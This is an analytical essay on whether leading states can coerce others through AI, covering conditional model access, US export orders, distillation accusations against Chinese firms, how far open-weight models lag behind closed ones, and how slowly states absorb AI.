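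The difficulty of demonstrating AI capability matters more for some threats than for others. When a supplier threatens to withdraw a model, the target's companies and ministries know from using it what they would lose, possibly better than the supplier does. An ability to do harm that the target has not seen is less useful for coercion, because the target may not believe it exists.

The problem is worst when the demand concerns the target's own AI. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look so alike that inspectors could not check compliance without seeing commercial and military secrets. A coercer that can't tell whether the target has complied may punish it even if it has, which raises q. Vaynman and Volpe think governments could reduce the problem by running military AI on separate hardware or giving it marks that others can verify.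 To that extent, the lack of a visible unit results from policy as well as technology.

### Commercial development and the "arms race"

Scharre's case against the term "arms race" helps explain why commercial development matters. He uses the definition in a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, which describes an arms race as abnormally fast, simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more states. The growth must come from their military competition rather than unrelated domestic forces, and the states must be roughly comparable in strength, with closely linked foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes as much as 25.

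The United States and China arguably meet the conditions about strength and linked policies, but Scharre finds that AI does not meet the one about spending. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, or about 0.7 percent of its budget. Private investment was much larger, but most of it did not go into weapons, so including it would make the word "arms" less apt. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1 percent of the defence budget and called the rivalry an "adoption competition".

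AI can be militarily important even if it takes up a small share of the budget, because armed forces can buy cheaply what private companies spent heavily to develop. Scharre also describes the competition as a security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer make others less safe, and he worries that each side will field AI before testing it properly.

Wallace's condition about the source of the growth matters more for coercion. If a state builds up its forces because a rival is doing so, the rival can influence the build-up by changing its own behaviour, and each can offer to hold back if the other does. But companies that develop AI for paying customers would have reason to continue even if the rivalry between governments ended. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) contrasts AI, which offers large military and economic rewards, with nuclear weapons, which governments value for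 military reasons but which have little economic appeal.

The premise is probably true of AI development as a whole, though less so of a single company. The June 2026 order covered Anthropic's customers and also the foreign nationals it employed in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a second letter two weeks later exempted those employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. A government can evidently disrupt one developer. To use its whole AI industry as leverage, it would have to convince a foreign government that it could stop all of its own developers and would keep them stopped.

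The premise also concerns only the leader's development, not the target's. If a state needs foreign chips or cloud services to build its own models, its progress may depend on how it behaves. Lonergan doubts that anyone can directly deter the development of a future superintelligence, but suggests that a coercer might have more success by credibly threatening a rival's energy supplies, data centres or access to advanced chips.

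### Conditional development and conditional access

The process argument is strongest against a leading state's threat that a rival must accept its terms or face an AI system the rival can't match. The rival sees that the leader's companies are already building the system for their customers and will continue to do so. It therefore expects the same harm whether or not it complies, so q equals p. The right-hand side of the compliance condition is then zero, and the rival has no reason to make even a small concession.

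Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, makes a similar distinction when discussing how to protect AI projects from attack. Defences that a state has already built are unconditional, and their effects are "baked in" to the attacker's decision, whereas a threat to retaliate depends on what the attacker does. A lead in AI that grows regardless of a rival's behaviour is also unconditional. It may frighten the rival or persuade it to invest more, but it gives the rival no particular reason to obey.

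The compliance condition can show how much of the harm remains useful to a coercer. Let u be the harm that the target expects from the leader's progress in any case, and let w be the harm that the leader can choose to inflict or withhold, such as cutting off access to a model. Defiance then has an expected cost of u + p·w, and compliance an expected cost of c + u + q·w. The u appears on both sides and cancels out, so the target complies when

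c < (p − q)·w

Suppose that u is 60, w is 40, p is 0.9 and q is 0.1. The most the leader can extract is a concession worth (p − q)w = 0.8 × 40 = 32 to the target. Treating the whole u + w = 100 as under threat would give 80. The 60 should be excluded, as the process argument holds, but the argument's conclusion also requires w to be zero, which its premises do not establish.

Development can even increase w. If the leader's next model is much better than anything else on the market, a user who relies on it has more to lose from a cut-off. The leader would have built that model anyway, but can still decide who uses it.

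The events of June 2026 show that access can be a separate decision. Anthropic says it received the US government's order on 12 June. It announced the same day that it was removing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, while its other models stayed available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The department revoked it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

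The cut-off was fast, but Americans lost the models too because, Anthropic said, it couldn't exclude only foreigners at short notice. According to Mayer Brown, the letter of 26 June was more selective and exempted certain trusted partners. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the United States asked a foreign government for anything in return for access. They are therefore evidence that a state can withdraw and restore a model, but not that it has coerced anyone by doing so.

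Withholding a model may also require less cooperation from its maker than using it does. *What Does Artificial Intelligence Really Mean for Global Politics?* (Lonergan, Weymouth and Godek) includes Stephen Weymouth's account of a dispute from February 2026. The US government wanted to be free to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful military purpose, but the company refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The government then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued. In June the company disagreed with the government again but obeyed within hours. Two disputes with one company are thin evidence, but a government can plausibly stop a service more easily than it can obtain one on its own terms.

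The June order also exposed a legal problem with restricting a model offered as a service rather than handed over as a file. American export rules mostly cover the transfer of goods and know-how. Handing over a model's weights probably counts, because the weights are the technology itself, but a remote user receives only the model's answers. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and that a bill to let the department regulate such access was still before Congress.

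*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, calls the legal basis of the order "novel and uncertain", and one of Anthropic's customers challenged the order in court. If the courts decide that access is not an export, foreign governments will have less reason to believe a threat to cut off access, at least until Congress changes the law. The government's control over access therefore affects p, much as its ownership of nuclear weapons does.

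A state that can make access conditional may choose not to. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny chips, cloud services, software and know-how to China and its partners as broadly as possible, whatever they agree to. Compliance would then bring no relief, so q would equal p for access as well, and the denial would be closer to brute force than to coercion.

The process argument best fits skills and systems already in use. Lonergan writes in the same article as Weymouth that even "autonomous" AI depends on skilled staff, who keep adjusting it as data arrive from the battlefield, so development and use happen at the same time. A state can't withhold or release that experience as it could a shipment of chips. Sarah Godek, the article's third contributor, instead emphasizes that most countries depend on the United States and China for models, data and above all compute, and that a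 quarrel with either could interrupt the supply. Lonergan and Godek can both be right because they are describing different parts of AI capability.

| Part of AI capability | Stock or process? | What a coercer can make conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A stock while the owner keeps the file private, but nobody can recall copies that others have made | Release of the file, until someone else obtains it |
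| Chips | A stock | The next delivery, but usually not the use of chips already installed |
| Skills | A process, because people learn by doing the work and take their knowledge with them | Some training and cooperation, but not what people already know |
| Access | Behaves as a stock, because the provider can grant, withdraw and restore it | Continued service, which matters as long as the user lacks a good substitute |
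| Systems in use | A process, because staff and software keep adapting to each other | The foreign services that a target's systems need, or the coercer's own use of its systems to do harm |

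## How quickly a lead passes to other states

A threat to withhold AI works only while the target lacks a good substitute, so it matters how quickly the leader's abilities reach other states. Many writers call this diffusion, but they also use that word for a state's uptake of AI at home, so "spread" is clearer. AI capability spreads through published methods, open-weight models, distillation (training one model on another's answers), stolen weights, and people who change jobs. It also spreads as the computing required for a given ability falls.

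### The channels of spread

Researchers who publish a method save everyone else the work of finding it. Even an unpublished method can spread once a product shows that it works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, without publishing its training method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of results on a benchmark called WeirdML, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model, though it did not fully catch up. Open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

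Open-weight release is the easiest route for the recipient, who only has to download a file. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top open models at about 1 terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, but a few are enough to run it. The developer can, however, decline to publish its next model. Most of the leading open-weight models of 2026 come from Chinese companies, so a state that relies on them can keep the models it has but depends on decisions made in China for upgrades.

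Theft could do the same for a closed model. Someone who stole the weights would have the whole model at once, but not the skills or computing power to build its successor. The 2026 American accusations against Chinese developers concern the answers models give, not stolen weights.

A lead can also pass to other states when staff change jobs. Barnett thinks that relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a handful of moves could matter. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cites a Carnegie Endowment analysis of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which 41 percent of the 2025 sample worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. These figures don't measure how often researchers move or how much they take with them.

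The last channel needs no contact with the leader's models or staff. Better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, and Barnett cites estimates of the annual reduction that range from 3-fold to 60-fold. According to an Economist article that The Straits Times reprinted as *AI has granted America vast new powers*, the United States has perhaps 15 times as much AI computing power as Europe. If Europe's share stays the same and it learns the better methods as they appear, it could train the equivalent of today's best American model after about two and a half years at the 3-fold rate, or about eight months at the 60-fold rate.

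One comparison suggests that followers can save even more computation. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ and scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's capability index. An 11-fold saving in that time is faster than even the highest estimate of algorithmic progress. Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, so the real saving may be smaller. Moonshot may also have had help from American models.

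### Distillation and the American accusations

In distillation, developers train a weaker "student" model on answers or task demonstrations from a strong "teacher" model. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents, which NDTV published as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve a model made by Alibaba. They paid for each answer once and could reuse it indefinitely.

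Distillation isn't illegal, and developers everywhere use it, but leading American companies restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that the six took billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from American models. It also alleges that they got around bans on Chinese users by going through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxy services known as "transfer stations".

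The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. China's foreign ministry called such accusations unfounded, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Its commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

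Large-scale distillation probably took place. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic linked more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models to Alibaba between May and July 2026, and more than 23 million to Moonshot. But the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they contributed to the finished models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the Chinese have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

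The agencies' advisory also wrongly lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. According to Epoch, Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September 2025, after that period and long after the first versions of R1 and V3. DeepSeek may have used it for later versions, but the error is a reason to be cautious about the claim that distillation is the core of the strategy.

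Distillation keeps the student dependent on the teacher. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, concluded that companies which distil American models "can never get ahead of us". That would be true of a developer that did nothing else, but a target state doesn't have to get ahead to make a cut-off bearable, so his conclusion offers little reassurance to a state attempting coercion.

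### How long the lag is

The best measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. A third country needs this comparison because it could fall back on an open-weight model if both leaders, the United States and China, shut it out. The measurements don't directly show the gap between the two leaders.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in May 2026. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

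Their test was lenient toward the open models. They resampled the benchmark results many times to allow for uncertainty, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of the samples. When they instead required the open model to have a higher central estimate, the lag rose to six months. An earlier Epoch study found that the lag averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

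Two things may still make the lag look too short. Epoch can't score models that companies keep to themselves, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, which may run the open models badly.

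The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Hacking matters more for coercion, and the evidence on it comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, with older closed models.

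AISI set 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a single flaw, and gave each model five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on simulated networks. One network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as a model from nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and the networks had no defenders.

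The open models were also cheaper to run. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. An attacker with a fixed budget could partly make up for a model's lack of skill by running it more often.

AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would match the much larger jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. A newer test suggests that at least one open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had not. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and an American government centre, found the model, released on 16 July, significantly below the most recent frontier models. It beat GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models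 by a wide margin*, but could not complete the hardest levels of a test in writing attacks on Google's Chrome browser.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. The American agencies say that Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5. Fable has safeguards meant to stop it from helping hackers, and a model trained on its answers would learn little about hacking if Fable refused to discuss it. This explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, safeguards against misuse also slow the spread of the abilities most useful for harm.

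| Measurement (2026) | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January–May | Best open and closed models on a general index | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Epoch AI, furniture test | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 and earlier closed models on single hacking skills | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 and earlier closed models on long attacks | Nearly 7 months |
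| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 and the newest closed models on hacking | Significantly behind, with no figure in months |

A lag in months shows how old a closed model the follower has matched, but not how far ahead the newest one is. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) showed the difference using another index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while Fable 5 had already scored 60. A large jump at the frontier widens the gap in ability immediately, but the lag grows only as time passes without a match.

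### A frontier that keeps moving

Suppose a state loses access to the best models and has to rely on open ones four months behind. The top score on Epoch's index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so the open models would score about 5 points lower, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

If the frontier stopped advancing on the day of the cut-off, the open models would steadily close those 5 points over the next four months, and the harm would end. Measured in points multiplied by months, the harm would total half of 5 × 4, or 10. A government facing that threat could wait, and would reject any demand that would harm it by more than that.

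If the frontier keeps moving at the same speed, the open models improve, but the state always stays 5 points behind and suffers 60 point-months of harm every year. A four-month lag therefore doesn't mean the threat expires in four months. The gap equals the rate of progress multiplied by the lag, so if progress doubled to 30 points a year and the lag stayed the same, the gap would double to 10 points.

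The real gap is probably larger than 5 points. Edwards and Emberson measured it directly and found an average of 8, with a 90 percent interval from 7 to 11. At 15 points a year, 8 points is a little over six months, which fits their stricter test better than the headline figure of four months.

The example also assumes that the cut-off doesn't affect the lag. That is reasonable when the leader excludes one small country, because Chinese developers would go on publishing open models. It is less reasonable if the leader withdraws its best models from everyone abroad, because Chinese developers would then find it harder to distil them. The lag may then be longer than the one measured in early 2026, when American companies were selling most of their best models.

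### When being behind hurts

A gap on a capability index harms a state only if it affects something the state wants to do. Much work has a fixed standard. If a ministry needs a model that can translate its documents accurately, the harm ends once an open model can do so, however far the frontier has moved on. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that models near the front are good enough for the overwhelming majority of uses, from manufacturing to health care. It makes an exception for certain military tasks in which a few milliseconds may matter.

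In a contest between states, how capable a model needs to be depends on the opponent's model. The Economist article describes a hypothetical attacker with version 5 of a model and a defender with version 4. If version 5 finds just one flaw in the defender's software that version 4 missed, the attacker gets in. On this view, even a small gap leaves a state exposed for as long as the gap lasts.

The example leaves out some of the defender's advantages. When a software company uses a frontier model to find and repair a flaw, the repair reaches its customers in every country, including those that can't use the model. Defenders can also limit what an intruder can do once inside. These protections do less for software a state has written for itself, such as the control systems of a power grid.

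A state that loses access also loses time to prepare. AISI points out that the lag between closed and open models gives defenders with access to the best closed models a few months to find their own weaknesses before attackers can download something as capable. A state without access gets the new ability only when the open model is released, at the same time as criminals, so it loses the whole head start of four to seven months. It is also behind any attacker that already has the frontier model.

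### Whether leads will widen

The lag could grow if the leaders protected their weights and research better or made distillation harder. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent. These figures are early and come from the company itself. Even a 99 percent cut to a collection as large as Alibaba's would leave about 1.5 million exchanges, and the Shanghai researchers used only 10,750 examples, though to teach a much narrower set of skills. Developers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes as harder to stop than direct collection.

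The most reliable way to stop distillation is not to sell the model, but that would be expensive. Anthropic says 80 percent of its consumer use is outside the United States.

Growing computing needs may prove a stronger barrier. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts private investment in AI in 2025 at about $286 billion in the United States and a reported $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures leave out government money, so they probably exaggerate the difference. But five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. Better algorithms make last year's model cheaper for a follower to build, but they don't cancel this advantage, because the leader can apply the same algorithms to far more chips and build something better.

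The evidence so far is mixed. Epoch's estimate has risen from 3 months to 4, while AISI's has fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the methods. Kimi K3's results suggest that the gap in hacking has widened again since the spring, but they come from preliminary tests of a single model.

### Four possible worlds

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) treats this uncertainty as a planning problem for countries other than the United States and China. Their best strategy depends on how fast the frontier advances and on what the paper calls the frontier premium, the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. Each can be high or low, which gives four scenarios.

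The Carnegie researchers call fast progress with a large premium "Chokepoint World." One company or a small group builds systems others can't easily copy, because huge amounts of computing drive the gains and the developers have learned to block distillation and keep their methods secret. The United States then has the means and the motive to restrict access, as it briefly did in June 2026, and countries divide into AI haves and have-nots. A threat to withhold models would be strongest in this scenario, because the target's loss would be large and would not shrink with time. The researchers advise the have-nots to find a place in the supply chain that the United States can't do without.

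The other scenarios are Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. In Tiered Access, progress is slow and the premium is large. A leader could still ration its best models, but a target would have more time to build or buy a substitute, so the leader would need to get its concession quickly.

Transform or Die applies when progress is fast and the premium is small. Everyone can get models nearly as good as the best, so being cut off does little harm. Governments are under pressure to reorganise their economies and armed forces before their rivals do, but no foreign government can lift that pressure in return for a concession. Adopt for Advantage applies when progress is slow and the premium is small. A threat to withhold models would achieve least in this case, and countries would gain most by using what is already available.

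Winter-Levy and his colleagues note that the two variables aren't independent, since heavy spending on computing may produce both fast progress and a large premium. The variables are also linked because a constant lag becomes a larger gap when progress speeds up, as in the moving-frontier example. The premium differs between uses, so a country can be in two of these worlds at once. With progress as fast as it was in 2026, its offices could run on open models at little disadvantage, as in Transform or Die, while its cyber defences depended on a few American companies, as in Chokepoint World.

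## How slowly states turn AI into power and dependence

A country can have access to an excellent model and gain little from it, because people have to change their software, their procedures and often their jobs before the model is much use. Absorption, meaning this uptake of AI into a state's own economy, government and armed forces, affects coercion differently from spread.

The spread of AI determines how easily a target could replace a withheld model, and the target's own absorption of AI determines how much losing the model would hurt. If every ministry in a country has downloaded a foreign model but hardly anyone uses it, AI has spread there but the country has not absorbed it, and a threat to cut off future versions would achieve little. The threat would be much stronger against a country whose banks all run on one American model that nobody else can match. Absorption also matters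 for the leading state, because a model adds to its wealth and military strength only through use.

### Ding's theory of skills and national power

Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, developed the main theory of how absorption affects national power in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the state that gains most from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is the one that puts it to work most widely, which may happen decades after the invention and in a different country. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says that a technology has an impact only when it reaches its potential users, and that for a general-purpose technology these include nearly every sector of the economy. He rejects an older view in which a state rises by inventing something first, dominating the new industry and profiting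 while rivals catch up.

Ding thinks the difference lies in how widely a country spreads the relevant engineering skills. A small elite of inventors can't adapt a general technology to every trade in an economy, so the country needs many competent engineers, along with training and common standards that help methods pass from one industry to the next.

Ding's historical cases are three industrial revolutions. In the first, France trained outstanding engineers at its elite schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, install and repair iron machinery, and it mechanised more of its economy. In the second, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, especially synthetic dyes, yet the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the American use of machine tools and interchangeable parts in many industries, and to colleges that trained many mechanical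 engineers. In the third, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because Americans used computers in more of their economy and trained more people to work with them.

Three cases are too few to separate the effect of skills from the other factors that favoured the winner. The United States also had a larger home market and more raw materials than Germany, and Japan's growth suffered after its share and property prices collapsed in the early 1990s. But the cases are evidence against the assumption that whichever state leads in the most advanced industry will end up with the most power.

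They also suggest long delays. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, cited in an IMF (2025) article, found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, about 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to raise its overall productivity much. Other industries then had to reorganise to use the technology, by moving workers into factories for steam and redesigning production lines for electricity.

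*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) extends the theory to armed forces, using electricity as its example. Ding and Dafoe expect the military effects of a general-purpose technology to be broad but delayed, and to favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Warships carried electric searchlights in the 1880s, but radar, which changed naval warfare far more, arrived half a century later. If AI follows this pattern, a frontier model will at first add little to its owner's military strength.

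The theory explains which states become powerful but not which can coerce others, because a leader cannot withhold or release widespread skills. The wealth these skills create helps a coercer indirectly, for example by paying for the forces it uses to make threats.

Writers who agree that absorption matters disagree about which country is ahead. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article, argues that China is probably outpacing the United States. It cites more than 100 million daily users of ByteDance's Doubao chatbot, more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, and China's 54 percent share of the world's industrial robot installations. The user and download figures are evidence that Chinese AI is spreading, but they don't show what people use it for. The robot installations are better evidence that Chinese firms are good at putting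 new machines to use, though a factory robot doesn't necessarily use advanced AI. Ding, by contrast, has argued that China is weaker at spreading technology through its economy than its record of invention suggests.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, draw on Ding's work in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to have profound effects and compare it to electricity, but they call it normal because they expect those effects to take decades, as with earlier general-purpose technologies, even if the models keep improving quickly. In their newsletter of the same name, they explain that a more capable model affects society only through a long chain of causes, and that many of the delays along it have nothing to do with the model.

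*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's talk for the World Bank, divides the chain into four stages: developing methods, developing applications that use them, adoption by individuals, and then adoption by whole organisations and societies.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
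| Applications | A code editor with AI built in | Studies of how much the product helps its users | The gap between being able to do a task and doing it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning and safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored closely to each user | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Progress at one stage doesn't guarantee progress at the next. Narayanan notes that an AI model can pass the bar exam, but that lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

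Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people almost immediately, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors said they used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent a year earlier.

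Public institutions can be even slower. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious. Governments run many of the systems that would have to change before AI made a state stronger, and customers can't switch from a slow ministry to a faster one.

They add that in competitive fields, such as legal services, gains in productivity can cancel out. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft documents faster, each may produce more of them. Similarly, if two states' armed forces both learned to plan operations in half the time, neither might gain an advantage over the other, although either would be worse off if it alone had failed to change.

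### Adoption and output in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects even if models improve rapidly, so a powerful new model does not refute them, but evidence about how much people use AI could. The older figures in Narayanan's talk show that about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but only for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. The talk's estimate of the resulting gain in labour productivity is between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. That is a quarter of the share of hours, which implies that AI made those hours about 25 percent more productive.

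The US Census Bureau regularly surveys American businesses about their use of AI. The share using it rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months on the same question, according to figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) and *AI and Employment* (by the economist Alex Tabarrok, August 2026). At that rate, about six points a year, it would take more than four and a half years for half of American firms to use AI. It could happen sooner, since adoption often speeds up in the middle of its course. But the share of firms using AI also overstates how fully businesses have absorbed it, because a firm that occasionally uses a chatbot counts as much as one that has rebuilt its operations around AI.

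*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article that MIT Sloan published in September 2026, reports Demirer, Musolff and Yang's finding that adopting AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 percent. Releases of finished software rose by only 30 percent, without a corresponding increase in downloads. With a 180 percent increase in coding, programmers were doing more than twice as much of it for each release.

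One likely reason is that writing code is only part of making software. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it. The result is striking because programming should be one of the easiest jobs for AI to change, since its products are digital and programmers can test many of them automatically. Some of the extra code may still have been useful in tools that companies use internally and never release, and a rise of 30 percent is large by the standards of most industries. But a government that measured its progress by the amount of code its staff produced would greatly overestimate its gains.

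### Why absorption could speed up

AI can help people install it, which earlier technologies such as the electric motor could not do. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to an old database, or teach an employee how to use it. If better models make these jobs easier, the next round of adoption should take less time than the last, and the history of steam and electricity will be a poorer guide to how fast AI will spread.

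Offsetting Behaviour's blog post *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes the trading firm Citadel Securities. The firm argues that even if AI can improve itself, its adoption won't accelerate in the same way, because people and institutions are slow to change. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly believe that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the AI system, such as a law that requires a doctor's signature. But they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

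The blog post's title refers to "Schumpeterian displacement", named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, in which new firms replace old ones that are slow to adapt. A bank built around AI from the start, for example, has no old routines to change. Displacement could speed up the absorption of AI in a competitive economy, but it would help much less inside the state, because tax offices and armies have no start-ups competing to replace them.

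A second argument for expecting delay is that AI needs practical experience to improve. Narayanan says AI has largely exhausted what it can learn from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows innovation. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, suggests that more advanced AI might need less of this feedback. Better models would then arrive sooner, but their users would still have to reorganise around them.

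*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to infer from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with past technologies, because a slow transformation can still be unlike any earlier one. This is a fair objection to the word "normal", but it does not make a threatened cut-off more effective today. A target that expects AI to transform its economy over 30 years may plan for that, but it would still lose little from a cut-off next month.

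Averages for a whole economy are also a poor guide to uses that need few people. A unit that breaks into foreign networks may need only a small staff, and it doesn't have to wait for hospitals or law firms to adopt AI. The Atlantic Council's *Mythos, not the Iran war, is the most significant geopolitical warning*, an opinion article, reports that central bankers and other financial leaders at the spring 2026 meetings of the IMF and World Bank privately raised concerns about Anthropic's hacking-capable model as often as they raised slow growth or international debt. Anthropic was still restricting access to the model. The officials could feel exposed even if their banks had not adopted AI, because those banks already depended on ordinary software with undiscovered flaws.

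Military use in early 2026 also appears to have been fast. *كيف تحافظ أميركا على تفوقها في الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* ("How does America maintain its superiority in artificial intelligence?"), an opinion article in the Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad, cites reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude with command software from the American company Palantir in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. At the end of February, on the first day of the war with Iran, American planners used AI to interpret satellite images, drone data and electronic intelligence. The article credits AI with enabling more than a thousand precise strikes in the first hours.

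This is second-hand evidence, and the article doesn't say how many strikes the planners could have organised without AI. The speed is also partly misleading, because the Pentagon began Project Maven, its programme to analyse drone footage with AI, in 2017 and had years to connect data sources and train staff before it added the newest models. Later models can use the same connections, so an armed force that has done this work may be able to adopt each new model in months, while one that hasn't would need years even if it obtained the same model.

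### From absorption to dependence

Slow absorption of AI weakens a leading state's threats in two ways. The leader's forces have gained less from its models than test scores suggest, so it can threaten less additional harm. The target has not built much around AI and would lose little if a foreign supplier withdrew it. In most countries, few hospitals, power grids or armed forces yet need a frontier model to function. Both limits weaken as states absorb more AI.

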